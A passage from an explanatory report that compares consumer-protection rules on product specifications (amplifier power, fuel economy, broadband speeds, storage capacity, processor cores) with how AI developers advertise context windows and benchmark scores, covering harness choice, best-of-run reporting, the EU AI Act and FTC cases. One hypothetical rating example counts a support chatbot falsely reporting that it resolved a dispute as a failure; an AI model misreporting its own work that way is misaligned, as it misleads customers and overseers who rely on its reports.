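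The FTC concluded that disclosing test conditions was unlikely to prevent deception. Most buyers don't understand the conditions, and converting one figure into another takes complex calculations. AI ratings could have the same problem. Even if two developers stated their rating conditions in full, a buyer might still be unable to tell which model was more reliable.

Since August 12, 2024, anyone who advertises an amplifier's power has had to use fixed values:

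| Condition | Earlier rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Impedance | 8 ohms, or another value if the amplifier was mainly designed for it | 8 ohms |
| Frequency range | Chosen by the manufacturer | 20 Hz to 20 kHz |
| Distortion | Chosen by the manufacturer | At most 1.0%, including noise |

Some other conditions resemble the thermal limits in a transistor's datasheet. The air must be at least 25 °C, so that a manufacturer can't cool the amplifier artificially. The amplifier first runs for an hour at one-eighth power, as the trade publication Audioholics reports, and then has to sustain its full rated power for at least five minutes. It must also meet the standard at every power level from 0.25 W up to the rated one. Similarly, a rating for effective context length should require a model to meet the standard at every length up to the rated one.

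Sellers have to label the test result "FTC Power Output Rating". They may print other power figures, but in type no more than two-thirds as high and with the words "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard". They can't put either statement in a footnote. A company that makes no claims about power doesn't have to run the test.

The FTC first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, which is inaudible. One commenter pointed out that every vacuum-tube amplifier the magazine *Stereophile* had reviewed in ten years would have failed, along with many transistor amplifiers. Their makers could not have advertised a standard power rating, so the FTC raised the limit to 1.0%. An AI rating scheme that required 99.9% reliability would similarly leave many useful AI models without a rating.

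A fixed test also has to resemble normal use, or its figures will be comparable but of little use to buyers. The FTC asked how people use home-theater amplifiers, which drive five or more speakers, but nobody supplied any evidence. It therefore kept its earlier minimum, which requires only the front left and front right channels to run at full power together. A buyer who plays all the channels loudly at once may get less power per channel than the amount stated on the label.

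The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that some products were not designed for the FTC's values. The FTC rejected the objection partly because the association named no manufacturer that the change would affect. The association later asked the FTC to exempt products designed before the amendments took effect, according to the FTC's *Petition for Rulemaking of Consumer Technology Association* (2024).

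The agency has since become more receptive. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes possible exemptions for older products and for devices with built-in amplifiers, such as soundbars, because the standard test may misstate the power these devices produce. The White House budget office was reviewing the proposals.

The best evidence for a fixed test is that the earlier disclosure rule failed. In the FTC's review, all but one of the 550 relevant comments supported keeping some kind of rule. That shows that people who care about audio equipment value having a rule, but it doesn't measure whether buyers choose better amplifiers because of one.

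### Fuel economy

New cars in the United States carry a label that gives their fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes the test, but carmakers do most of the testing themselves. The car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road. To set the rollers, engineers work out the road load, the force that air and tires exert against the moving car. If their figure is too low, the car will use less fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

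Hyundai and Kia did not follow the prescribed procedures for calculating road load, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Hyundai Kia Settlement*. The US Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* also alleges that the companies chose favorable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average. The companies overstated fuel economy by 1 to 6 mpg, depending on the vehicle. A driver whose car was labeled 40 mpg but got 34 would burn about 66 extra gallons over 15,000 miles.

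Choosing favorable results can raise a figure even if every test is sound. Suppose a car's test results are normally distributed, with an average of 35 mpg and a standard deviation of 1 mpg. A company that reports the best of ten tests will advertise about 36.5 mpg on average. An AI developer that runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the best run inflates its score in the same way.

The EPA discovered the problem in 2012, when it tested some of the cars itself. That November, the companies corrected many of their ratings and began compensating owners for the extra fuel. They settled with the government on November 3, 2014 (EPA, *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement*, 2014). They agreed to pay a $100 million penalty, spend about $50 million on preventing future violations, and give up emission credits worth more than $200 million. The total is over $290 for each of the nearly 1.2 million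 vehicles in the case.

The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The prescribed test did not prevent the inflated labels, but the EPA could check the labels against it. If each carmaker had designed its own test, the agency would have had much more trouble showing that a figure was wrong.

### Broadband speeds

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints about advertisements, using codes written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) and its broadcast counterpart, BCAP. From April 2012, guidance from CAP and BCAP let companies advertise an "up to" broadband speed if at least 10% of customers could get it. But ASA research found that most people expected a speed at or close to the advertised one.

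CAP and BCAP changed the guidance, effective May 23, 2018. An advertised speed should now be available to at least 50% of customers between 8 and 10 p.m., when networks are busiest, and advertisements should describe this median speed as "average".

The committees considered several other measures. A 24-hour figure would have hidden the evening slowdown. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile would have given more information, but people tend to overestimate where in a range they will fall. A speed that every customer could get would have depended on the slowest connection and given most people little information about their own speed. All 16 organizations that responded to the consultation wanted to replace the 10% standard, and most preferred the median at peak time.

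The 50% test is a recommendation. Under CAP and BCAP's guidance, *Broadband speed claims*, a speed that passes the test is unlikely to mislead. A company can use a different basis, but if someone complains, it must convince the ASA that its figure isn't misleading. The guidance therefore has less force than the amplifier rule, although it gives companies a strong reason to use the 50% test.

Advertised speeds fell within months. A study by the consumer magazine Which? found that 11 of the 12 biggest providers had lowered the speeds on some of their deals, according to the National Infrastructure Commission's *Which? findings demonstrate need to invest properly in future broadband services*. ISPreview's *Cheapest Advertised Broadband Speeds 41% Slower Since ASA Ruling* (2018) reports that advertised speeds fell by an average of 41% on the cheapest deals and by 15% across all deals. Many older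 copper-line services went from "up to" 17 Mbps to an average of about 10 Mbps. Virgin Media's advertised speeds rose because its cable network was more consistent.

The connections had not changed, so the drop shows roughly how much the old wording had overstated their speeds. But some of the new numbers may also be inaccurate. ISPreview noticed that many providers advertised the same averages as their competitors, although each has different customers and should get different results. Some small providers were also still using the old "up to" figures.

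A median speed corresponds to 50% reliability, but across households rather than over time for each household. Someone at the end of a long copper line will get a slow connection every evening, and buyers can't tell from the median whether they are in the slower half. CAP's *Broadband and telecoms speed claims* therefore tells providers to urge customers to check what speed they are likely to get. If a significant share of customers can't carry out normal activities such as streaming, advertisements must also quantify the problem, for instance by stating what percentage of customers get less than a certain speed.

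CAP's advice also covers the difference between an estimate and a guarantee. BT, a UK broadband provider, advertised a "Stay Fast Guarantee" with a speed for each customer's address. The ASA ruled in December 2021 that customers would take that speed as a guaranteed minimum, when it was an estimate that BT could revise. An AI developer could similarly mislead buyers by calling an average benchmark score a guaranteed success rate.

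### The US test for deception

Most product figures have no prescribed test, so the FTC judges them under a general ban on deception. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) defines a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived.

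A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable if either is false. For example, a developer might advertise that a model "handles a million tokens" and mean only that it accepts them. If many reasonable buyers took this to mean that the model could reliably answer questions about a text of that length, the narrower meaning would not be a defense.

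Sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so it would presumably expect software engineers to understand more about a context window than the public does.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies wouldn't pay to advertise something that buyers didn't care about. Information about a product's performance is also usually material. In a 1965 case, a company sold a remedy for tiredness that helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. The FTC treated that limitation as material. The remedy worked for some buyers, just as a model with a low success rate sometimes gives the right answer.

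Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. Litton Industries, for example, advertised survey results and disclosed in fine print that the surveys covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC found this disclosure inadequate because it contradicted the headline's impression of who had taken part. In the same case, the FTC accepted a fine-print note that the technicians serviced "Litton and one other brand", which was a minor qualification.

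Sellers also need evidence before they make an objective claim. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the seller has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. By this logic, a company that advertises "99% accurate" without testing its product has misled buyers even if the figure turns out to be right. The agency has since applied the same duty to claims about AI products. The 1983 letter doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but the lawyer's 20 correct answers out of 20 would be a poor basis for a 99% claim.

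The FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who disappoints those customers loses repeat business and so has less reason to lie. That caution would give an AI company only limited protection. Even if a monthly subscription is cheap, a customer would need many trials with known answers to find out whether a model succeeds 95% or 99% of the time.

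When buyers have no way to compare products, the FTC can require a standard measurement even if no individual claim is deceptive. It did this for home insulation, whose makers had no common way to measure how well it kept in heat. The agency reasoned that leaving buyers without this information was unfair because they could not reasonably protect themselves from a bad choice.

### Gigabytes and bytes

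Private buyers can also sue over a misleading specification, usually under state consumer law. Storage makers have faced several such suits because "gigabyte" has two meanings. It is 1,000,000,000 bytes in decimal units and 1,073,741,824 bytes in the binary units that many computers use. A drive sold as 500 GB in decimal units shows up as about 466 GB on those computers. Western Digital and Seagate settled suits over this difference in the 2000s, so those cases did not establish which meaning a seller may use.

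SanDisk, which makes flash drives and memory cards, fought a later suit and won. John Dinan, a Californian, had bought a 64 GB flash drive expecting binary gigabytes. The drive held about 59.6 binary gigabytes, 6.9% less than he expected, although the court papers give the gap as 6.7%. The back of the package stated that "1 GB = 1,000,000,000 bytes". According to the order *Dinan v SanDisk May 2019 dismissal* (2019), Dinan called this statement inconspicuous fine print and contrasted it with the large colored number on the front.

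The federal district court dismissed the suit in May 2019. JD Supra's *Another One Bytes the Dust*, a summary of the decision written for lawyers, identifies an asterisk next to "GB" on the front of the package as the most important fact. The asterisk pointed to the definition on the back, so a reasonable buyer could find out what SanDisk meant.

Dinan tried again with two other buyers, who had bought a memory card and a 256 GB flash drive. In *Dinan v. SanDisk LLC*, the three argued that SanDisk had not adequately disclosed the difference between its decimal gigabytes and the binary ones that many computers use. The court dismissed the new complaint as well in 2020, ruling that the buyers would have no valid claim even if the facts they alleged were true.

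The buyers appealed, and in *John Dinan v. Sandisk LLC* (2021) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. California's "safe harbor" doctrine protects a seller from a consumer suit over something that the law clearly permits. Tushnet (2021) explains in *Regulatory safe harbor bars claim over meaning of “gigabyte”* that statutes allow the use of metric units as NIST publishes them, and NIST defines "giga" as exactly one billion.

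SanDisk won in the district court largely because its package disclosed the definition, and on appeal because the definition was official. The appeals court marked its decision as nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later courts. The decision also protects only the use of a unit that the law already defines, so a company couldn't use it to defend a drive that held fewer than 64 billion bytes.

### AMD's eight cores

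A processor core is the part of a chip that carries out a program's instructions, and a chip with more cores can do more work at once. AMD advertised some of its "Bulldozer" chips as having eight cores. The chips contained four modules, each with two cores that shared some hardware. Two buyers, Tony Dickey and Paul Parmer, argued that only independent cores counted. They sued under California consumer statutes, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Class Certification*.

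The case went on for more than four years. In June 2017, the district court dismissed part of the complaint but let the rest proceed (*Dickey v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc*, 2017). AMD then argued that the buyers should not be able to sue as a group, since a "significant majority" of people understood "core" as the company did. The Register's *Core blimey... When is an AMD CPU core not a CPU core?* (2019) reported that the judge, Haywood Gilliam, found this unpersuasive. He considered it premature to decide what buyers understood by the word, which was a central question in the case.

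On January 17, 2019, the Northern District of California certified a class, which allowed Dickey and Parmer to sue on behalf of other buyers. Certification means the claims have enough in common for a court to hear them together, but it doesn't mean that AMD had misled anyone.

The Register (2019), a technology news site, asked its readers what a core was and received 4,214 votes. Of these, 47% said that a core should be fully independent, 28% agreed with AMD that cores could share hardware, and the rest were undecided. Online poll voters are not a random sample of processor buyers, but this much disagreement even among a technology site's readers suggests that AMD would have had difficulty showing that the term had one accepted meaning.

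The two sides settled before a trial could resolve the question, and the district court gave the settlement preliminary approval in October 2019. AMD agreed to pay $12.1 million into a fund for people who had bought any of seven chips from its website or while living in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Advanced Micro Devices $12.1 Million CPU Class Deal Approved* (2020), the court gave final approval in February 2020 and awarded the buyers' lawyers $3 million, about a quarter of the fund.

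In a statement quoted in AnandTech's *AMD Bulldozer 'Core' Lawsuit*, AMD maintained that the allegations were "without merit" and that it had settled to end the distraction. A judge who approves a settlement decides whether the terms are fair to the class, not whether the company broke the law. AMD's payment therefore doesn't establish that "eight-core" was a false description.

### Slow memory and engine horsepower

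Nvidia's GTX 970 graphics card is a closer parallel to a context window. It had the 4 GB of memory that Nvidia advertised, but the last 0.5 GB was much slower than the rest. A game that needed 3 GB would run normally, while one that needed nearly all 4 GB could slow down when it used the last part. In the terms used for AI ratings, 4 GB was the nominal maximum and 3.5 GB was the effective limit for full-speed use.

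Buyers sued Nvidia, which settled. No court ruled on whether a company may count slow memory toward an advertised total, so the case leaves open whether a product must work well at its advertised capacity or only accept that much data.

Lawn-mower buyers similarly accused mower and engine manufacturers of overstating horsepower, and the manufacturers also settled. Engineers measure gross horsepower on a test stand without the engine's usual air cleaner and exhaust, and net horsepower, which is lower, with those parts attached. A mower needs both parts to cut grass, so its owner never uses it under the conditions of the gross measurement.

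### Lawful and misleading maximums

Only one of these private suits, SanDisk's, ended in a ruling on the disputed figure. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more than the settlement, so the other cases are weak evidence of what the law forbids. The rules and guidance better indicate what regulators consider a fair specification.

SanDisk benefited most from being able to cite an official definition of "giga", whereas AMD had to argue about what buyers thought a core was. For a language model, "one million tokens" is ambiguous in a similar way to "eight cores", because a buyer may assume that the model can reliably use all the text it accepts.

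Regulators also want figures to reflect typical conditions, such as a warm amplifier in a living room or a broadband connection in the evening. They don't always require a figure that nearly every product or customer will reach. The broadband guidance requires only a median speed, while US aviation rules require strength values that 99% or 90% of an aircraft material will meet. Failure is more serious in aviation, where a broken wing fitting can bring down an airplane. An AI rating for general consumers might reasonably use a lower reliability level than one for hospitals, as long as the seller states the level.

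The sources seem to conflict on qualifiers. An asterisk helped SanDisk win in the district court, but the amplifier rule bans asterisks for power ratings. The size of the correction may explain the difference. SanDisk's note changed the expected capacity by about 7%, and anyone who read it could do the arithmetic. Changing an amplifier's impedance from 8 to 2 ohms can raise its measured power more than two and a half times, and few buyers could work out the effect. The gap can be far larger for AI. GPT-4.1's advertised context window was more than 60 times its effective length on NoLiMa, and a footnote would be a poor place to disclose a gap that large.

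It also matters whether buyers can check the figure themselves. Someone who plugs in a flash drive can see its capacity, and a broadband customer can look up the likely speed at an address before signing a contract. The ASA expects advertisers to make their claims checkable. In 2022, it accepted Virgin Media's method of measuring average speed but found that the company had not given people enough information to verify the claim. Verifying a 95% success rate for a language model takes at least 59 test cases with known answers. Few buyers will do that before subscribing, so they depend on the seller to run the test and publish enough detail for others to repeat it.

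## What AI developers disclose and what the law requires of them

AI developers publish many test results, but these usually lack some of the information a buyer would need to turn them into a rating. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra is a good example because many of its footnotes explain how the company ran its tests.

### What OpenAI publishes about GPT-6 Astra

The launch page lists about 40 benchmark results. For each one, as for the retrieval scores discussed earlier, OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting. The company ran the tests in its research environment or through its programming interface. It warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because ChatGPT has different instructions and tools.

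OpenAI splits the information about input length between this page and one for developers. Together they give the following:

| Part of a rating | What OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Context window | 1,050,000 tokens, on the developer page |
| Scores by input length | One retrieval task, at 256K–512K and 512K–1M |
| Number of trials | Not given for the retrieval task |
| Error bars | None in the tables |
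| Effort setting | The best of any setting, without naming it |
| Harness | Described in footnotes for some tests |

The context window holds both input and output, so OpenAI accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input to leave room for 128,000 tokens of output. The lawyer's 900,000 tokens of contracts would just fit, but the 512K–1M range in the retrieval test extends past the longest input a customer can send.

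The missing trial counts matter most for small benchmarks. One of OpenAI's tests uses 20 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 5.5%. Since 5.5% of 20 flaws is 1.1 flaws, the score must average several runs or give partial credit, but OpenAI doesn't say which. With only 20 flaws, the standard error of Astra's score from the choice of flaws alone could be as large as 11 points.

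Sol's 5.5% score also depended on a limit of 300 turns per attempt. OpenAI says in a footnote that the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI gives two success rates:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
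| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

If Sol's attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed on 96.2% of tasks. The actual figure is far lower, so Sol mostly fails on the same tasks each time. OpenAI doesn't report pass^4, the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeed. If the one-attempt score is the average of the same four attempts, Astra's pass^4 could be anywhere from 54% to 84%. A buyer who needs consistent results can't narrow that range from the published figures.

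OpenAI also changed some numbers after it published them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found five altered metrics. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test from 4.2% to 2% and back. It changed the math score of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Some of the gaps in OpenAI's own tables are smaller than that. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Astra scored 74.1%, only 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a reader can't tell whether the lead is real.

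A system card, the longer technical report that accompanies a model, could supply the missing details. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, found that Astra's card omits even the number of test items in the hallucination benchmark. Without that number, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 4.2%.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how few actions that takes, so it isn't a simple success rate. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes how it tested the model in two harnesses.

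A game takes many separate requests to the model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features each developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

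ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six effort settings:

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

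Changing the harness affected the score far more than raising the effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning before its answers than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Effort also made much less difference in the adapter, where all six scores are within about 3 points of each other, than in the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. Someone repeating the test therefore needs to know both the harness and the effort setting.

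OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter scores. According to TNW, a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. The difference is small, but luck slightly inflates the highest of six scores.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 97.5% in the adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%.

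ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by release date, lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without specifying the harness. This can't be the Standard result, so it presumably comes from an adapter. If so, Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one harness and trails it by 2 in the other.

The same table lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, measured with the Standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, measured with the adapter. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison.

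Effort can change rankings on other tests too. Fable 5.2 leads an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, it ties with its closest rivals at 62 points (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### Why developers test at full strength

Developers argue that a bare test setup misrepresents what customers can get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, since the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, which kept earlier reasoning.

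This argument is reasonable because, as TNW notes, the adapter relies on documented features that any customer can use. The higher score therefore describes something people can buy. But OpenAI's 99.9% applies to the model with two features switched on, and a customer whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests should expect results closer to the Standard score.

ARC Prize decided to report both results, clearly labeled, because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions and the adapter measures how well each one works with its maker's tools. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts different settings for different developers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

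An outside party may also build a stronger harness than the developer's. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with Nvidia's harness. "Full strength" therefore means the best result anyone has found so far, which can rise without any change to the model.

Tests for misuse also need to measure a model's maximum capability. OpenAI removed Astra's production safeguards before testing its hacking skills, and on one test it also removed a six-hour time limit. Without safeguards, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known software flaws. That score is useful to a regulator, but a security company that bought Astra for this work would find that the version on sale refuses to write such attacks.

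### Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to everyone but limits Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected customers. When Fable's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performs like Mythos. But some customers encounter the switch more often than others. Anthropic set the safeguards to redirect most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist might rarely get the model whose scores appear in the benchmark table. For this customer, whether the rating applies depends on the subject of the question.

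Anthropic's documentation gives the context window, and its system card for these models gives scores at 256K and a million tokens. The launch page claims more loosely that Fable "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Those tasks involve more text than the window can hold at once, and the model uses its own notes to keep track. A buyer could easily take this to mean that Fable can read several million tokens in one request.

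Anthropic supports the claim with a card game, Slay the Spire. Being able to save notes in files helped Fable three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, and Fable reached the final act three times as often. Neither figure is a success rate. Three times as often could mean 15% of games instead of 5%, or 90% instead of 30%.

Google has published at least one long-input result in a more useful form. Its November 2025 launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, a model that is now outdated, gave two scores on a retrieval test with eight similar items. The model averaged 77.0% on inputs of up to 128K tokens and scored 26.3% on inputs of a million tokens. The separate score showed buyers how poorly the model did on this test at its advertised maximum.

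Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have less control over the conditions in which their models run. When Alibaba released two Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows in January 2025, it said the smaller one needed at least 120 GB of graphics memory to use the full window. It recommended running them on its own version of the software and warned that accuracy could fall beyond 262,144 tokens on the earlier version of the software. Willison, a software developer, quotes both statements in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, a collection from his blog. The warning comes close to stating an effective limit, but it doesn't include a success rate.

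Willison gave the smaller model about 63,000 tokens of computer code and asked for a description, but it seemed to describe only the last file. Ollama, the program running the model, had a default limit of 2,048 tokens, so the model had received about 3% of the text. Raising the limit to 80,000 tokens used up the computer's memory, so although the model can handle the advertised million tokens, it could not do so on that computer.

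A developer may test its model in a competitor's harness. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that every evaluation of GLM-5.3, a more recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Naming the harness helps customers because they can use the same one.

### Higher prices for long inputs

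OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles for the whole request and the output price rises by half. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44. The lawyer would pay $18 to send all 900,000 tokens at once, or $9 to send them in 18 batches of 50,000.

Since a price threshold is one of the few published numbers below the full context window, an engineer might take it for the length up to which the model works well. There is a simpler explanation, which is that longer inputs take more computing power and memory. Willison's posts show how the thresholds vary:

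| Model | Input length at which the price rises |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 272,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from March 2026 | No increase |

When Anthropic dropped its surcharge for Opus 4.6, it changed what customers paid for a long request, not how accurately the model read it.

Overall prices are no better as a guide to reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra but scores 5 points higher on the general-ability index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra and scores about the same. A company that paid more for GPT-6 Astra expecting it to be more reliable would have had no evidence for that.

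### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires sellers of high-risk AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are. High-risk systems include AI that sorts job applications, decides who gets credit or grades students, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it.

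If a company sells a tool that screens job applications and knows that it makes more mistakes on files longer than 50 pages, Article 13 would require the company to disclose this. The articles therefore cover three parts of an effective limit: a metric, an expected level and the conditions that affect that level.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't prescribe a test, so two sellers could declare figures that buyers can't compare, as amplifier makers did. The two articles also don't require the instructions to state a confidence level or the number of trials. The provider must keep dated and signed test reports in its technical documentation, but this is for the authorities rather than buyers.

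These duties bind the provider, the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name. This includes companies outside the EU that sell there. The lawyer's contract reader would probably not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judge research and interpret the law, but not a tool that helps a private lawyer read supply contracts.

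The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set its high-risk requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check the current consolidated text, because the 2024 dates may be out of date.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

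A different set of duties covers general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which other companies build into their own products. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires the developer to give those companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum information, including the maximum size of inputs and outputs, for which it gives "context window length" as an example. EU law therefore explicitly requires the nominal maximum but not an effective context length. Still, a developer that knew its model became unreliable at half the window would find it hard to argue that this wasn't a limitation.

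Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also document their evaluation results and methods for the Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to publish this documentation. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless their models are in the systemic-risk class.

If a company builds its job-application tool on someone else's language model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to declare an accuracy level for the whole product. The company has to test its own product to find that level, because the model developer's benchmark scores come from other tasks and often from another harness.

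The United States has no general federal counterpart to these duties, but NIST has written voluntary guidance. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations recommends that evaluators quantify the statistical uncertainty in their results, share details of how they ran the tests, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. OpenAI's page for Astra gives some details of its tests in footnotes on harnesses and limits, but it does little to quantify uncertainty, since its tables have no error bars.

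### Enforcement over accuracy claims

US authorities have used general consumer law against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The cases below compare each claim with what the authorities alleged:

| Company and product | Claim | What the authority alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing |
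| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Probably inaccurate; no competing figure |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Among the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the 100 best algorithms in NIST's tests |

The FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025 and finalized the order that August. According to the agency, Workado presented its detector as suitable for many kinds of writing, but the underlying model was trained only to classify academic text. An accuracy of 53% would be almost useless on an evenly mixed set of human and AI writing, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

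The order forbids Workado from making claims about effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado also had to notify customers. The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy level.

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces, a company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given Pieces patient data for this purpose. The attorney general's office concluded that the error rate Pieces advertised was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such a measure in future, it will explain what the measure means and how it was calculated.

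By the zero-failure formula, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination to support, at 95% confidence, its claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000. Someone would also have had to check each summary against the patient's record. A company that reviewed 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors could honestly believe its rate was that low, but the result would support only a rate below about 1 in 3,300.

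NIST already tested facial recognition software from many companies, so the FTC could compare IntelliVision's claim with a public ranking. That made a vague phrase like "among the highest" much easier to check. No such ranking existed for summaries of hospital records.

The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that the FTC made final in early 2025.

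All four cases began in 2024 or 2025 and ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the disputed claims. None concerns context length. A case about a context window would be harder to bring than the one against Workado, which directly claimed 98% accuracy. The authority would first have to show that buyers reasonably read the window's size as a claim about accuracy.

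## A rating sheet for a language model and the objections to it

A developer could make its context window less ambiguous by printing measured limits next to it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sketches a similar record for an imaginary customer-support chatbot. Each trial is a whole conversation about a disputed bill, and the chatbot fails if it gives materially wrong advice, leaks private account details or falsely reports that it resolved the dispute. The company accepts the chatbot only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations fail. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the chatbot doesn't qualify. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give those figures. The chatbot would have passed with the same failure rate over about 1,400 conversations.

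### The worked sheet

Alder 2 is an invented model with a one-million-token window. Its developer rates it on three tasks involving supply contracts:

- **Named clause:** find one clause that the user describes.
- **Clause list:** list every clause that allows a price rise without notice, and no others.
- **Price on a date:** work out what a product cost on a given day, by finding the original price and applying every later amendment.

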